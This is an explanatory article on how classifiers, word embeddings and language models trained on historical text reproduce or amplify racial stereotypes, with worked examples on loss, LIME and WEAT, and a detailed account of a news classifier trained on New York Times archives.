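# How AI models trained on historical data reproduce and intensify racial stereotypes

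## Stereotypes, stigma and how a classifier learns from past records

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. When the examples are records of what people did, wrote or decided, the model learns the patterns in those records, some of which concern race. Much of the research looks at classifiers, models that assign an input, such as an article, a photo or a person's file, to one or more categories. More recent work also covers language models, the systems behind chatbots. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 79 papers from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It concluded that researchers who looked for racial bias in NLP systems had usually found it, though a survey of published papers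 cannot show how often others looked and found nothing.

A racial stereotype is a generalised belief that ties a racial or ethnic group to a trait, role or behaviour. It can be flattering, such as the belief that Asian Americans are good at mathematics. Abbasi, Friedler and Scheidegger (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, locate the fault in attributing features that a few members share to every member of the group. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of the models that score chatbot answers during training, uses a narrower definition, counting a trait as a stereotype only if its link to the group reinforces an existing social hierarchy. The broader definition is easier to use for measurement because researchers can detect a link between group and trait in a model's output without first deciding whether it affects the group's social standing. Field and colleagues treat race itself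 as a product of history and power rather than of natural difference, and they point out that the race a person claims can differ from the race others perceive.

Stigma is a mark attached to a group that lowers its members' standing in the eyes of others. Sociologists usually describe it as a process in which people label a difference, link it to a stereotype and separate "them" from "us", so that those labelled lose status and face discrimination. This process depends on the labellers having power. Stereotyping is therefore part of stigma, but a stereotype does not always stigmatise. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) classes a remark as stereotyping if it presents a group's members as all alike, and as stigmatising if it marks them as immoral, dangerous or deviant. The belief that Black people are prone to crime both stereotypes and stigmatises them.

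These beliefs can cause representational harm, which occurs when a system demeans or misdescribes a group. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) gives an example from online advertising, where searches for first names common among Black people brought up a greater share of ads containing the word "arrest" than searches for first names common among white people. Misdescription can also be a factual error. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) discusses a news story about a white man who told a Black man that the bar they were in was "not for blacks" and then attacked him. A summarising model described the victim as white, which makes the attack incomprehensible and hides its racism.

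Allocative harm occurs when a person loses an opportunity or a resource, such as a job, a loan or medical care. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a British medical school that had too many applicants in the 1980s and built a program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years. The people who made the earlier decisions were biased against women and applicants of immigrant background, and so was the program. Allocative harm and the harm of stereotyping can each occur without the other. Abbasi and colleagues take up the point that depicting Black people as inherently more criminal is a harm even if the depiction affects no hiring decision.

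### How a classifier learns

The usual way to build a classifier is supervised learning, which means learning from examples already marked with the right answer, or with what somebody took to be the right answer. Suppose a newspaper wants a program to pick out stories for its crime page. Its archive holds 10,000 old stories, and librarians marked each one as crime or not crime. Each story is a training example. Its features are the information the program receives about it, in this case which words it contains. Its label is the mark the librarians gave it.

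The program has a weight for every word, arbitrary at first. To score a story, it adds up the weights of the words in it and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. During training, a formula called the loss assigns a penalty based on the mismatch between the score and the label. With the most common formula, cross-entropy, a story that the librarians marked as crime gets a penalty of about 0.1 if its score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if its score is 0.1. The training procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, and repeats this until the penalty stops falling. With the final weights, the program matches the librarians' filing about as closely as this kind of program can.

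The classifier scores each new story using the same weights. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a story as crime. A common choice is 0.5, but an editor who wants to miss fewer crime stories might set it at 0.3 and accept more false alarms.

The word "burglary" will rightly get a high weight. Now suppose the newspaper's reporters seldom went to Eastfield, a mostly Black district, except to cover crimes. Across the whole archive, one story in ten carries the crime label, but among stories that mention Eastfield, six in ten do. A positive weight on "Eastfield" can then lower the loss too. Other words reduce this effect, because the classifier can recognize a story containing "burglary" and "arrested" as a crime story without using the district's name. But those words seldom account for every label, so training can still give "Eastfield" some positive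 weight. A story about a school-board election in Eastfield then starts with a higher crime score than the same story set in a white suburb.

The loss does not distinguish "burglary" from "Eastfield", because both words correlate with the label and both improve the match with the archive. "Burglary" correlates with the label because burglary is a crime, while "Eastfield" does so because of where and when editors sent their reporters. Neither reason appears in the features, the labels or the penalty. Every label in the archive may be correct. Deleting a column for race would not help, because the data never had one. "Eastfield" is a proxy, a feature that is not race but carries information about it. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that filtering out explicit mentions of race fails because a proxy such as a postcode can carry the same information.

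Johnson gets a similar result from a method that has no such loss. A program labels each person "good" or "bad" with computers by majority vote among the people in its training data who are closest in age. The code contains no rule about the elderly, but if most of the older people in the data are labelled "bad", the program will label the next older person "bad" too.

Poor sampling could have produced this pattern, for example if the programmer collected the data at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media. A prejudiced labeller could have produced it too. The pattern could also appear in a careful sample with accurate labels if older people in that society really do have more trouble with computers, possibly because of how the society has treated them. This last case is harder to deal with because there is no recording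 error to correct, and Johnson doubts that unproblematic training data exist in some social domains.

A model may reproduce such a link or strengthen it. If the program marks six in ten new Eastfield stories as crime, as the librarians did, it reproduces the link. If it marks eight in ten, it ties Eastfield to crime more strongly than its training data did, which is called bias amplification. The comparison is fair only if the new stories resemble the old ones; otherwise a change in the news could be mistaken for an effect of the model. The medical school's program only reproduced a bias "already in the system", according to the British medical journal that reported on it.

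Nobody can yet predict which of these a given dataset will produce. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that fairness research has mostly measured bias after training, and that no theory predicts it from the make-up of the data. For example, including women in a certain share of the training pictures of a profession does not ensure that an image generator will draw them at that rate. The researchers argue that each of a language model's several training stages could amplify, preserve or dampen the bias it receives.

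### Where bias can enter

The right fix for a problem depends largely on the stage at which it starts. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined colleagues at a hospital. A researcher's model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men, and it improves when she adds records of more women who had heart attacks. Her co-worker's model, trained on human ratings of job applicants, scores women as unsuitable, and it doesn't improve when he adds many more women. More data helped the first model because its data included too few women, but the ratings used to train the second were skewed, and more ratings from the same source repeat the skew.

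Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm. Historical bias comes from the world itself, so it is present even when the data are perfectly measured and sampled. Representation bias comes from sampling too few of the people or things that the model will be used on. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and about 1 per cent from China, and classifiers trained on it did worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from under-sampled countries such as Pakistan or India. The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge. The Eastfield archive has historical bias if the aim is to sort what the newspaper printed, and representation bias if somebody uses it to learn what goes on in Eastfield.

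Measurement bias can arise from the labels or from the choice of outcome. Annotators may bring prejudices to their labels. Designers may also lack data on the outcome they care about and use a recorded one in its place. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that judges the quality of work by counting errors. A factory under stricter inspection will show more errors even if its workers make no more of them, and the higher count may then lead to still more inspection.

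Aggregation bias arises during training when one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. For example, researchers studying the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret them, and learned that some lines that sounded like threats were lyrics by a local rapper. Learning bias comes from modelling choices. When engineers shrink a model to save memory, for instance, it tends to stay accurate on common kinds of example but lose accuracy on rare ones.

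Testing can hide these problems when the test data include too few people from a group. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a system could fail on them and still score well overall. Suresh and Guttag call this evaluation bias. Their last category, deployment bias, is a mismatch between a model's intended purpose and its actual use, as when courts use a tool that predicts reoffending to help set sentence lengths. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists nine sources of bias, with separate entries for labelling and for feedback, in which a model's outputs become part of new data.

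The evidence runs roughly in order from the world to the use of models. It starts with a news classifier trained on *New York Times* articles and the associations that models draw from wording. It then covers annotators, image captions, arrest records, the training process, the later tuning of language models, and feedback.

Not everyone accepts that bias has so many sources. In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, responded that such systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, disputes the general claim with a case that involved no training, and so no faulty dataset to repair. For the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards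 that were still short of teachers assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start.

The case shows that a neutral rule can discriminate when applied under unequal conditions, but not that learning methods themselves add bias. Field and colleagues report a more directly relevant comparison of 200 systems that different teams submitted to a shared task in sentiment analysis (judging the feeling a text expresses). The organisers gave every team the same training data, but the systems differed in how much racial and gender bias they showed. This is still not clean evidence that learning methods add bias, because the teams could also use outside data.

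### Whether a model can be racist

Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is from who is to blame for it. A dataset or model can be biased even when the people who made it were careful and well-intentioned. Some philosophers would say that without someone to blame there is no discrimination. Binns (2017) explains this objection in *Fairness in Machine Learning*. On what Binns calls mental state accounts, discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's state of mind, such as contempt, animosity or a preference for their own kind. A classifier has no such states, so on these accounts it cannot discriminate and, by the same reasoning, cannot be racist.

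Defenders of mental state accounts can condemn developers who built the bias in on purpose or negligently overlooked it. They can also criticise a model that learned from prejudiced human decisions as a kind of pooled judgement, much as one might criticise the verdict of a prejudiced committee. Binns grants both replies but regards them as special cases, and suspects that ideas about equality explain what is wrong with unfair algorithms better than the notion of discrimination does. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) likewise stresses the difference between a system that is unfair because its designers were biased and one that is unfair because it reflects a society organised by race.

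Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, argues that a bias need not be a belief. In Johnson's example, a woman named Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. One evaluator has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. Another sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary seems less suitable, for reasons that would not hold up under questioning. The third is a computer program trained on the careers of past students, and most of the successful ones were men. All three go from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable". Johnson counts whatever leads them from the first to the second as a bias, whether it is an avowed belief, an unconscious association or a measure of similarity to past cases.

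Bias in this sense is not always bad. The human visual system assumes that light comes from above, and that assumption is usually right. Johnson therefore needs a further way to tell harmful biases from useful ones. Johnson also discusses the rival view of the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, so that every bias is by definition a fault. Anyone using Kelly's definition must say which norm the system breaks, and people may well disagree about that.

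This section examines models' outputs, so it leaves open whether "racist" is the right word for something without beliefs. A researcher can change only the name on an application, or the district in a news story, and see whether the model's score changes, without having to decide what, if anything, the model believes.

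## A news classifier trained on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007

*The New York Times Annotated Corpus* (Sandhaus, 2008) contains more than 1.8 million articles that the newspaper published between January 1987 and June 2007. Library scientists tagged over 1.5 million of them by hand with people, places, organisations and topics from a fixed vocabulary. These tags can serve as labels for a topic classifier.

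One of the topic tags was "blacks". Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues came across it while using a classifier trained on the corpus to study the news. They thought the term was antiquated and set Black Americans apart, and in *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (2025) they tried to find out which stories the classifier attached it to and why.

### The archive and its labels

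The classifier gives each news story a separate score for each of about 600 topic labels, the most frequent ones in the corpus, so a story can receive several labels or none. It first converts the story's words into word vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for words used in similar ways. The vectors came from Google News text and the labeled stories from the New York Times, so the classifier draws on two bodies of past journalism.

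"Blacks" is the 52nd most used label in the corpus. It appears on 22,332 articles, or 1.2 per cent of the total, and a near-duplicate, "blacks (in US)", appears on 9,317. Use of the label fell between 1987 and 2007, and so did use of the word "blacks" in the articles. The word was ordinary newspaper English at the time. *The New York Times' changing racial labels* (Sillesen, 2015) reports that the paper began to use "African-Americans" in the 1990s and that "blacks" was still common there in 2015. Many news organisations have since revised their style, but the classifier can only assign labels from the list it was built with.

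The current rule at the *Times* is to tag the focus of an article and not everything it mentions, according to the newspaper's taxonomist Parrucci in *Tagging tool at The New York Times*. If the indexers of 1987 to 2007 worked in a similar way, they would have filed a story about a Black surgeon's new technique under medicine and kept the label "blacks" for stories about race itself. A classifier trained on that label would learn to pick out stories that treat Black people as a topic, which is a narrower and odder category than stories about Black people.

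The labels that most often accompanied "blacks" fit this reading. The top five were "blacks (in US)", "politics and government", "discrimination", "education and schools" and "elections". "Discrimination" accompanied "blacks" 17.34 per cent of the time, and a label for race relations did so 8.85 per cent of the time. Bhargava and colleagues give no comparison rate for the rest of the archive, but probably far fewer than one in six *Times* articles carried the "discrimination" label.

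The paper also reports a correlation of 0.82 between the word "blacks" and the label. The figure accompanies a chart of use over time, so it may compare yearly totals, which would show only that the word and the label declined together. If it compares individual articles, the classifier could have predicted the label largely from that one word.

### Finding the words behind a score

Researchers can look up the weight of "Eastfield" in a classifier that has one weight per word, but not in one built on word vectors, because its weights apply to the numbers in the vectors. Bhargava and colleagues therefore used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced for explaining a single prediction by any classifier. The user must be able to run the classifier many times but doesn't need to know how it works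 inside.

Suppose the classifier has given an article a score of 0.35 for "blacks". LIME makes many copies of the article and deletes a random selection of words from each, removing every occurrence of a selected word. The classifier then scores each copy, and LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Under the default settings described in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), a copy missing half of its distinct words has a weight of about 0.5, and one missing three quarters has a weight of about 0.14.

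Finally, LIME fits a simple formula to the scores:

score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b_d z_d

Here d is the number of distinct words in the article, and each z is 1 if the copy still contains a given word and 0 otherwise. The fitting procedure chooses the b values that minimize the sum of the squared errors, with each squared error multiplied by its copy's weight. If copies with "racism" score about 0.25 higher than otherwise similar copies without it, "racism" gets a b of about 0.25. The user sees a short list of the words with the largest b values as the explanation.

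LIME can expose a classifier that gets the right answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that classified online messages as about Christianity or atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on messages held back for testing. The influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

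Bhargava and colleagues ran LIME on twenty randomly chosen articles from each of four collections and averaged the weights of the ten most influential words. "Racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" all raised the score for "blacks". Terms for Asian Americans, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people did not appear among the influential words. The researchers suggest that the sampled articles may not have mentioned these groups, or that newspapers wrote about them differently or gave little attention to their concerns in those years. All the sampled articles had scored above 0.2, so the lists show which words help a story score above that threshold but reveal little about relevant stories that scored below it.

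The smaller entries on such lists are unreliable. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives sensible explanations for linear models and simple decision trees, but their proof does not cover more complex classifiers. In one of their experiments, the word "came" counted for or against the same prediction depending on how sharply LIME reduced the weight of copies with more words removed, and they know of no principled way to choose that setting. The number of copies also affects the explanation. The default is 5,000, and the news study used 1,000. On a set of film reviews, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that below about 4,000 copies, slight changes in the number produced very different explanations. Long articles make this worse because LIME has to estimate the effects of more words.

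I would not expect these problems to overturn the finding about "racism" and "racial".

 It agrees with the indexers' own pairing of "blacks" with "discrimination", which does not depend on LIME.

### Policing, courts and the highest-scoring stories

The four collections were two random samples from the training archive and two sets of stories from April 2023, almost sixteen years after the archive ends. A researcher read the 25 stories in each collection that scored highest for "blacks".

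| Collection | Articles | Main subjects of the 25 highest-scoring stories |
|---|---|---|
| *Times* archive, labelled "blacks" | 5,000 | Police, juries, lawsuits, racism and discrimination |
| *Times* archive, not labelled "blacks" | 5,000 | Mixed, with history and educational institutions most common |
| US national media, April 2023 | 8,163 | Police, juries, lawsuits, racism and discrimination |
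| Black US media, April 2023 | 437 | Mixed, with more stories about individuals and fewer about policing |

Bhargava and colleagues connect these readings with earlier research, which found that coverage of Black Americans concentrated on criminality, victimhood and poverty. The match is only partial, because some of the police stories were about diversity in police forces or violence against Black people, and neither kind presents Black people as criminals. The readings link the label to the justice system and discrimination, which is broader than the stereotype of Black criminality. Only one person read each article. The team also lists as a limitation that none of them identifies as Black American, and they asked Black researchers and newspaper editors for feedback.

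The top 25 of 5,000 stories are the most extreme 0.5 per cent, and older figures suggest that they are not typical of what the *Times* printed. Hoffmann's 1991 article *Racial Stereotyping in the News* reports a study by Carolyn Martindale of how the paper covered minorities, mainly Black Americans. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the share of that coverage showing people in careers, community events and other everyday life rose from 29 to 68 per cent, while the share on civil rights fell from 65 to 20 per cent. Stereotypic coverage, which Martindale defined as showing Black people in antisocial behaviour or as athletes and entertainers, rose from 6 to 12 per cent. The *Times* archive begins in 1987, near the end of that period. If everyday stories still made up most of the coverage, many of them probably never received the label "blacks", and the classifier had little chance to connect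 the label with such stories.

Studies of other groups and later years also have mixed results. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bleich, Callison and colleagues, 2021) examined 185,244 articles about Latinos in 17 US newspapers from 1996 to 2016. Crime and illegal immigration were the most negative themes, but the overall tone was neutral. Pew Research Center (2010) found that US coverage of African Americans in 2009 and early 2010 tended to focus more on particular episodes than on broader issues. The most covered episode was a white police officer's arrest of a Black Harvard professor, which accounted for nearly four times as much of this coverage as either the economy or health care.

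*A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) compared the *Times* with Fox News from 2012 to 2022. Poverty was the topic most strongly tied to Black people, who were the subject of 50.7 per cent of Fox's articles on it. In *Times* articles with a Black victim and a perpetrator, the perpetrator was White 92 per cent of the time. However, the study used AI models to identify topics, races and roles, and the models' labels for race in text matched those of human coders only 73 per cent of the time, so some of the pattern could come from the models.

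These findings do not show whether the *Times* classifier amplifies the links in its archive. Police and court stories ranked first in both the labelled archive sample and the national news of 2023, as expected if the classifier applies the old pattern to new text. A comparison with the archive would require knowing how often the classifier pairs "blacks" with a policing label, but Bhargava and colleagues' results do not show this because they set the other labels' scores aside.

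### Why stories from Black media scored low

The researchers had expected stories from Black media to score second highest for the label "blacks", after archive articles that indexers had given that label. They compared stories that passed a threshold of 0.2, which they had earlier found useful for displaying labels in their research tool. Among these, stories from Black media scored lower than those from any other collection, including the archive articles without the label.

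Bhargava and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the language of the training data and the way journalists write for Black audiences. Part of that mismatch may predate the classifier. In *Racial Politics and News Media Coverage of Black Resistance to Police Violence*, Gaede and Oliver (2026) compared the *Times* with two Black newspapers, the *New York Amsterdam News* and the *New York Beacon*, on protests over four cases of police violence between 1997 and 2000, within the archive's period. The *Times* quoted the police more and used more party-political vocabulary. The Black newspapers used more words about brutality, justice, community and the history of Black protest.

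Newspapers gave different accounts of the funeral of Patrick Dorismond, whom an undercover officer shot dead in March 2000. The *Times* described crowds shoving down barricades and gave details of two injured officers. The *Amsterdam News* reported that people pushed the barricades aside because the police had failed to clear a way for the funeral procession. The *Beacon* reported police beating mourners. A classifier trained only on the *Times* would learn to associate such an event with its choice of words.

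Gaede and Oliver did not test a classifier, so the connection with the low scores is an inference, and other explanations are possible. Newspapers with mostly Black readers may have less need to state the race of the people they write about, which would remove some of the words that raise the score. Sample size also affects the comparison of the top 25 stories, which make up nearly 6 per cent of the articles in the Black media collection but 0.3 per cent in the national collection. The Black media stories therefore come from much further down the ranking, which alone would tend to make them more varied and lower-scoring. Sample size does not explain the low scores among all the stories above the threshold.

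An editor who raised the threshold above 0.2 would therefore probably miss a larger share of the relevant stories from Black media than from national outlets.

### Stories newer than the archive

To test the classifier on recent events, Bhargava and colleagues hand-picked eight articles on subjects where they suspected it would make mistakes. They report scores for six, two of which were about hostility to Asian Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. One, from CNN, scored 0.04 for "blacks" and was classified as health coverage. The other, from Fox News, scored 0.35, enough to receive the label, mainly because it contained the word "racism".

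The classifier had no suitable label for the group in either story. The corpus had labels relating to Asian people, but indexers had used them too rarely for them to be among the 600 the classifier learned. Bhargava and colleagues say the label "blacks" works partly as a "racism detector". The CNN result shows the limits of that description, since a story about racism can score close to zero if it lacks the expected words.

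The other four articles were about Black Lives Matter, a movement that began after the archive ends. Three scored between 0.65 and 0.77, and the word "Black", which had a strong link to the label, raised their scores the most. The fourth, a Fox News article about the movement's fundraising, scored 0.02. It mostly used the abbreviation "BLM", which had no such link. During the archive's years, "BLM" was already in use for the federal Bureau of Land Management.

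These tests show that both kinds of error can happen, but not how often, because the researchers chose articles where they expected problems. Savage (2025) makes stronger claims in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, a post on the Media Cloud project's website. The post describes articles with words such as "racial" or "minorities" as "automatically flagged", whichever community they concerned, and stories that used only "BLM" as "missed entirely". In the paper, those words raise a score without guaranteeing the label, and the evidence on "BLM" is a single article about fundraising, which cannot establish how the classifier treats every story that uses the abbreviation.

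MIT News Classify, a package of topic classifiers developed in 2020, was also trained on the corpus and its tags, and some of its models went into a project called Improve The News. Different models can learn different associations from the same articles, so testing one classifier does not replace testing another. Test results have become harder to trace to the training data because the data provider withdrew Sandhaus's corpus from its distributor's catalogue in early 2024.

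## How patterns of wording become associations inside a model

The *New York Times* classifier used word vectors, also called embeddings, derived from Google News text. If embeddings already associate a racial group with a trait, a classifier built on them has that association available before its own training begins.

### How neighbouring words place a word

One common way to learn embeddings is to have a model guess missing words. *Speciesism in everyday language* illustrates this with the phrase "please put the knife on the table". The training procedure removes "knife", and the model predicts the missing word from the words on either side. Every word in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, random at first. The model combines the lists for the surrounding words into a probability for each candidate. The procedure then shifts the numbers slightly to make "knife" more probable, and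 repeats these steps across a very large body of text.

"Fork" fits the same gap and many others that "knife" fits. The easiest way to make both words probable in those gaps is to give them similar numbers, so they end up close together. "Tuesday" fits different gaps and ends up elsewhere. GloVe, another widely used method, starts from counts of which words occur near each other, and it also places words with similar neighbors close together.

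Names pick up associations in the same way. If one first name appears in an archive mostly in wedding notices and another mostly in crime reports, their embeddings drift apart, one towards "bride" and the other towards "arrested". This can happen even if no sentence claims that people with the second name are criminals. Likewise, in the imagined archive that covered Eastfield mainly for its crimes, "Eastfield" would drift towards "burglary" even without the librarians' marks.

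### Measuring an association

Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Two lists that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, two at right angles have 0, and two that point in opposite directions have −1. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0.

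A single pair of words proves little, because most words have several meanings. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) therefore compares whole lists: two sets of target words, X and Y, such as names common among white and Black Americans, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. In the form given in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020), each target word w first gets a score:

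s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

With invented numbers for four names, the calculation looks like this:

| Name | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words | s |
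|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Greg | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Lakisha | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Jamal | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.02 |

The averages are 0.08 for the first two names and 0 for the last two. The standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.045, so d is about 1.8. To judge whether chance could produce such a gap, the researcher splits the names into two groups in every possible way, or in many random ways. Four names allow six splits, and only the original gives a gap as large as 0.08, so the p-value is one in six. Real tests use dozens of names and can produce far smaller p-values.

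The effect size has a maximum of 2, and it measures how cleanly the two groups separate rather than how far apart they are. Dividing every s in the table by ten would leave d at 1.8. So d can be high even when the gap is too small to matter much to a classifier that uses the embeddings. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

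### Names and pleasantness

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are quicker when the task pairs flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairs are swapped, and psychologists take this difference in speed as a sign that the ideas are linked in the mind.

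The researchers described their results in detail in a 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam et al.). They took ready-made GloVe embeddings trained on web text and reused the word lists from the psychology experiments. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. White Americans' names were closer to pleasant words than Black Americans' names were, with an effect size almost as large, 1.41, and a p-value below 10⁻⁸.

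The draft also tests names from a field experiment on hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names, and applicants with white names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. In the embeddings, the white names were again closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed that pleasantness could stand in for an interview invitation. The result doesn't show that employers absorbed their preferences from text.

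The list of unpleasant words included "jail", "poverty", "murder" and "assault". A name could lie close to these because newspapers wrote about poor or heavily policed neighbourhoods, even if no text expressed dislike of the people who lived there. But the researchers ran the hiring names again with a shorter list, whose unpleasant words were general ones such as "agony", "nasty" and "awful". The effect size was still 1.28, so words about crime and poverty cannot account for most of the result.

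*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used longer word lists from a standard dictionary of emotional and social vocabulary and again found that white names were more closely associated with pleasant words. It found no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names, which is some reassurance that the method does not find bias between every pair of groups.

These effect sizes resemble those from tests on people (1.17 in the original experiment on names, with 26 participants), but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing them, because an effect size from people reflects how much individuals vary, while embeddings contain only words. The researchers also had to drop some Black names that appeared too rarely in the web text, and they removed an equal number of white names at random. A WEAT score also does not show whether training strengthened the association, because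 nobody computed an equivalent score for the text itself.

### A century of American text, and South African news

An association between a group and an occupation in embeddings may reflect a stereotype or the jobs that members of the group actually do. To distinguish the two, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared embeddings with US census data. They used the Google News embeddings and nine sets trained on American books and other historical text, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. As a further check, they trained embeddings on the *New York Times* Annotated Corpus for every year from 1988 to 2005, the same archive from which the news classifier learned its labels.

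Garg and colleagues represented each ethnic group by the average embedding of its common surnames and measured which occupations were closer to one group than to the others. In the Google News embeddings, Asian surnames were associated with "professor", "physicist", "chemist" and "engineer", and Hispanic surnames with "housekeeper", "janitor", "mechanic" and "cashier". The occupation closest to white surnames was "smith", because Smith is also a surname, and they left it out of their statistical analysis.

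These associations partly tracked real employment. Occupations closer to Hispanic surnames in the embeddings tended to have a larger share of Hispanic workers (p < 10⁻⁵), and the same held more weakly for Asian workers (p < 0.05). As the share of Asian Americans across occupations rose over the decades, their average association with those occupations rose too. The embeddings had picked up historical bias in the strict sense, meaning an unequal division of work that the text recorded fairly accurately.

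For women, Garg and colleagues could separate stereotypes about occupations from actual employment. Online workers had rated how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. When Garg and colleagues used both these ratings and the true share of women in each occupation to predict the embeddings, only the ratings remained significant. The embeddings followed what people believe about an occupation more closely than who works in it. The ratings concerned gender, so extending this result to ethnic groups would be a guess. Black Americans do not appear in the comparison, probably because surnames distinguish them poorly from white Americans.

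A model can learn an association stronger than census figures justify without amplifying bias, because the writers of the books and news stories it was trained on may have already exaggerated the pattern.

*The news in black and white* (2025) applied the method in South Africa, where Black people are the majority. It trained embeddings on articles about COVID-19 vaccination from 76 South African news sources and found consistent racial bias in how the coverage treated socioeconomic matters. The researchers checked the results against human ratings, among other methods. The results on health were weak and mixed, and the researchers think they probably depended on the choice of articles. They suggest that the pandemic strengthened links between "Black" and words for ill health, but confirming this would require comparable articles from before 2020.

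### When a language model acquires stereotypes

The embeddings described so far give each word one fixed list of numbers. A language model instead computes a new list each time a word appears, based on the text before it, and passes the lists through a series of processing steps called layers. The last layer produces probabilities for the next word. The model is still trained to predict words, so co-occurrence can still shape it, but a researcher can no longer look up a single position for "Lakisha".

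Many tests compare the probabilities a model gives to different sentences. StereoSet offers three versions of each sentence, one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. For example, a chess player might be described as Asian, Hispanic or "fox". The bias score is the share of cases in which the model gives a higher probability to the stereotyped version than to the one that goes against it, so 50 per cent means no overall lean. The nonsense version is used to check whether the model handles language well enough for the score to be meaningful. CrowS-Pairs is a similar test that uses pairs of sentences. Both scores measure how often a model favours the stereotype, but not how strongly.

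Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, ran these tests on more than 780 checkpoints, copies of models saved at intervals during training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the bias scores rose most steeply in roughly the first 7 per cent of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and then changed little. Across the pretraining checkpoints, the race score on StereoSet rose closely in step with the model's skill at predicting text (a correlation of 0.87).

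The change in race bias was smaller than that correlation might suggest. On the 508 race pairs in CrowS-Pairs, the untrained model favoured the stereotyped sentence 267 times (53 per cent). It did so 302 times (59 per cent) at the end of pretraining and 286 times (56 per cent) after all later training. With so few pairs, each percentage is uncertain by about four points either way, so the final dip may be due to chance.

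An untrained model is not neutral either. Another model, Pythia, scored 44 per cent on race before training, fell to 26 per cent within 64 training steps, and later settled somewhat above 50. Very early in training, a model has probably learned little more than how common each word is, and one sentence in a pair often uses more common words than the other.

Yahia and colleagues think that models acquire stereotypes so early because stereotypes are frequent word pairings, which a model learns along with the rest of the language. They checked this against the training text, using pointwise mutual information:

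PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(u, v) is how often v appears within 40 words of u. If the words occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the PMI is 2. For a sentence about Italy being full of "lazy" or "diligent" people, the researchers compared the PMI of "Italy" with each adjective. When the stereotyped pairing had the higher PMI, the model tended to favour it, even after they adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. The relationship was absent before training and present from step 2,000 onwards.

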